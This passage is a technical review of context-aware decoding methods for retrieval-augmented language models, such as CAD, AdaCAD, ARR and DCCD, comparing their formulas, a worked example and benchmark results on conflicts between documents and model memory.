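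Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that CoCoA's public code differs from the published method. At its default settings, the code fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a further correction, which together amount to CAD with a = 0.5. In their tests, CoCoA lowered Llama3-8B's score on Natural Questions from 31.6 to 22.2 percent, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 44.6 to 49.3.

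The set-ups clearly differed, since even the scores for ordinary decoding are 13 points apart. But the code doesn't explain the original gain either. When Wang and colleagues tuned CAD's strength for the same model and dataset, it reached only 44.4 percent, so it is unclear what computation produced the published scores.

### The strength at which the answer changes

Jiang and colleagues show that these methods are all versions of one formula, which they call a power family:

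q(y) ∝ p_pri(y)^(1−τ) × p_ctx(y)^τ

At τ = 0 the model uses only its prior, and at τ = 1 it decodes as usual, with the context. Values in between blend the prior and with-context distributions (interpolation). Values above 1 move past the with-context distribution, away from the prior (extrapolation). CAD corresponds to τ = 1 + a.

They prove that interpolation gives the distribution closest to the prior among all those within a set distance of the with-context distribution. Extrapolation instead favors distributions that are close to the with-context distribution and far from the prior. In both cases, distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions through their log-probabilities.

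The log-odds between two answers change in a straight line as τ rises. If L_pri and L_ctx are the log-odds of B over A without and with the context, the two answers tie at

τ* = −L_pri / (L_ctx − L_pri)

In the running example, L_pri is log(0.2 / 0.7) = −1.25 and L_ctx is log(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.22. The threshold is 1.25 / 1.03, or about 1.22, which matches the earlier result that a must exceed 0.22.

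The theory's two main kinds of conflict are "correction", where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, and "resistance", where the reverse is true. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the threshold lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, so raising τ from 0 to 1 makes the model's answer right in one case and wrong in the other.

This conclusion assumes that adding the document already changes the model's most probable answer. In such a correction case, ordinary decoding is already right and extrapolation isn't needed. The running example doesn't meet this assumption, because A is still the most probable answer with the document. The example's threshold is above 1, so only extrapolation can produce B. The theory therefore doesn't cover the prior overrides that Shi and colleagues designed CAD to handle.

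### Testing correct and incorrect documents

To test both kinds of conflict, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with three wordings of one question, one passage with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. They first asked a model all three questions without a passage, and counted its memory as right if it answered all three correctly and wrong if it missed all three. They dropped the other facts. They then tested 400 questions for correction, 400 for resistance and 400 for agreement, in which memory and passage are both right.

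Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), chooses between interpolation and extrapolation for each token. It compares the highest token probability with the document to the highest without it. If the probability with the document is greater, ARR sets τ to 1 + s. Otherwise, it sets τ to 1 − s. Here s is the divergence that AdaCAD uses. The table gives exact-match scores, which count an answer as correct only if it matches an accepted answer.

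| Ordinary decoding / CAD / ARR | Correction (%) | Resistance (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 / 21.8 / 75.0 | 4.5 / 0.8 / 33.3 | 64.8 / 21.3 / 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 / 70.5 / 88.0 | 5.3 / 0.3 / 22.5 | 82.8 / 25.0 / 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 / 25.8 / 85.8 | 1.0 / 0.3 / 15.8 | 86.0 / 36.3 / 88.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 / 66.0 / 84.3 | 1.8 / 0.5 / 17.0 | 93.8 / 72.5 / 93.8 |

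ARR raised exact match from below 6 percent to between 16 and 33 percent when memory was right and the document wrong. That is a large relative gain, but the models still failed in at least two thirds of these cases. Three of the four models lost between 2 and 4 points on correction, although the abstract reports no loss. Qwen2.5-7B also fell from 60.4 to 48.4 percent on Natural Questions, where the passages are reliable.

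Ordinary decoding already handled most correction cases on this benchmark, which left little for extrapolation to correct, and scores generally peaked near τ = 1. Few of these questions can have resembled the running example. This is consistent with Kortukov and colleagues' finding that models seldom keep a wrong answer when an accurate document contradicts it.

The next table applies each method to the running example, treating the answers as single tokens.

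| Method | τ | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | A, by 1.25 to 1 |
| CAD, a = 1 | 2 | B, by 2.2 to 1 |
| AdaCAD | 1.04 | A, by 1.2 to 1 |
| COIECD | 2 for both answers | B, by 2.2 to 1 |
| CoCoA, published formula | Almost 0 | A, by 3.5 to 1 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | B, by 1.3 to 1 |
| ACD | 0.46 | A, by 2.2 to 1 |
| ARR | 0.96 | A, by 1.3 to 1 |

AdaCAD's correction is in the right direction but too weak. ARR moves the model slightly back towards A, because the highest probability is 0.7 without the document and only 0.5 with it. A document that contradicts a confident memory often makes a model less certain, and both ARR and ACD give the document less weight when that happens. This helps when the document is false, but leaves the prior override in place when the document is right.

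### Answers that run on or stop short

Extrapolation also affects when a model stops writing. Suppose the model has just completed a correct answer. The probability of stopping is 0.6 with the document and 0.9 without it, and the probability of continuing is 0.4 with the document and 0.1 without it. CAD with a = 1 gives continuing a weight of 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and stopping a weight of 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4, so the model continues.

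Jiang and colleagues saw this in Llama3-8B. When asked which country has the most pyramids, the model answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it went on to copy a whole sentence from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral-7B sometimes wrote rows of underscores or fragments of web pages. Such text was presumably very unlikely under the prior, so a small rise in its probability could give it a large weight, as with the stray word in the earlier calculation.

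Some of CAD's poor scores therefore reflect the grading. A reader would accept a full sentence about Sudan's pyramids, but it fails exact match. On the agreement questions, Llama3-8B with CAD scored 21 percent on exact match and 38 percent on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. With ordinary decoding, the model scored 65 and 74 percent, so CAD did make the answers worse, though by less than the exact-match scores suggest.

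Kim and colleagues note that a chat model may begin with a phrase such as "According to the given context" when it has a document and answer directly when it doesn't. The distributions with and without the document then differ because of phrasing, and a method that amplifies the difference may make the phrase more likely as well as the answer.

All these methods also need the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Companies that offer models such as GPT-4 and Claude only through an online service generally don't provide these probabilities, so most users of those models can't apply CAD or its successors.

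### Boosting words from the source

Two methods from 2026 change what the program compares. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus δ to the logit of every token that appears in the source, instead of subtracting the prior. This multiplies the odds of each such token over any token outside the source by e^δ. If the document in the running example contains B but not A, a bonus above 0.22 is enough to make B the answer. If the document contains both, a fixed bonus leaves their odds unchanged, so it would not help with the passage about Coldplay's halftime show, which also named Beyoncé, the model's wrong answer.

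More elaborate versions scale the bonus by the difference between the distributions with and without the context, or give larger bonuses to source words that receive more attention and are closer in meaning to the rest of the source. The results fit the calculation above. On questions whose passages agreed with the model's memory, the most elaborate version scored 60 to 73 percent, compared with 48 to 67 percent for CAD. When the answers in the passages were swapped, the boosting methods scored 11 to 36 percent, compared with 74 to 87 percent for AdaCAD.

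Boosting did better than CAD on summaries. Llama3-8B's FactKB score on short summaries of BBC articles was 45.8 with CAD and 66.9 with the version of boosting that scales the bonus by the context's effect. The main results don't include ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much boosting improves on it.

The paper estimates that every version of boosting needs slightly more computation than CAD. But the estimates appear to leave out CAD's second run of the model, since they put CAD's extra computation at less than 0.002 percent of an ordinary decoding step. The fixed bonus needs no second run, and the scaled bonus needs only one for the whole answer, so both should need less computation than CAD.

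### Weighing several documents

CAD treats everything in the prompt as one context, so it can't help when retrieved documents disagree with each other. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare documents instead of comparing context with memory. Their method, DCCD, first asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question and records the probability of "yes". At every token, it adds a measure of how certain the model's next word is when it has only that document. The new logits are

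logits with all documents + ε × (logits with the best document − logits with the worst)

where ε is the difference between the best and worst documents' scores.

The researchers tested DCCD on 568 questions about invented company facts, such as how much a grocery chain had reduced its food waste. Each set of documents contained one current, correct document among others that were false, outdated or irrelevant. No model could answer any of the questions from memory. Accuracy was low for every method, and lower with ten documents than with five.

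| Accuracy with five documents (%) | Ordinary decoding | CAD | DCCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4 | 10.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8 | 17.8 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 |

CAD made almost no difference, which is expected when the model has no remembered answer to subtract. It also scored within a point of ordinary decoding on four public datasets, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured heavy losses from CAD on older models. DCCD's gains on the public datasets were mostly under 2 points. With ten documents, DCCD needs eleven runs of the model for each token, compared with two for CAD.

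Most of DCCD's advantage came from checking whether each document could answer the question. Without that step, Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy with five documents fell by 6.3 points, below that of ordinary decoding. But a false or outdated document can also contain a complete answer. DCCD has no separate check on whether a document is true, and the test documents contained only indirect clues, such as an earlier date or tentative wording.

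ARR has a similar weakness. It chooses between memory and document based on which produces the more confident prediction, and a model can copy a false answer with high confidence.
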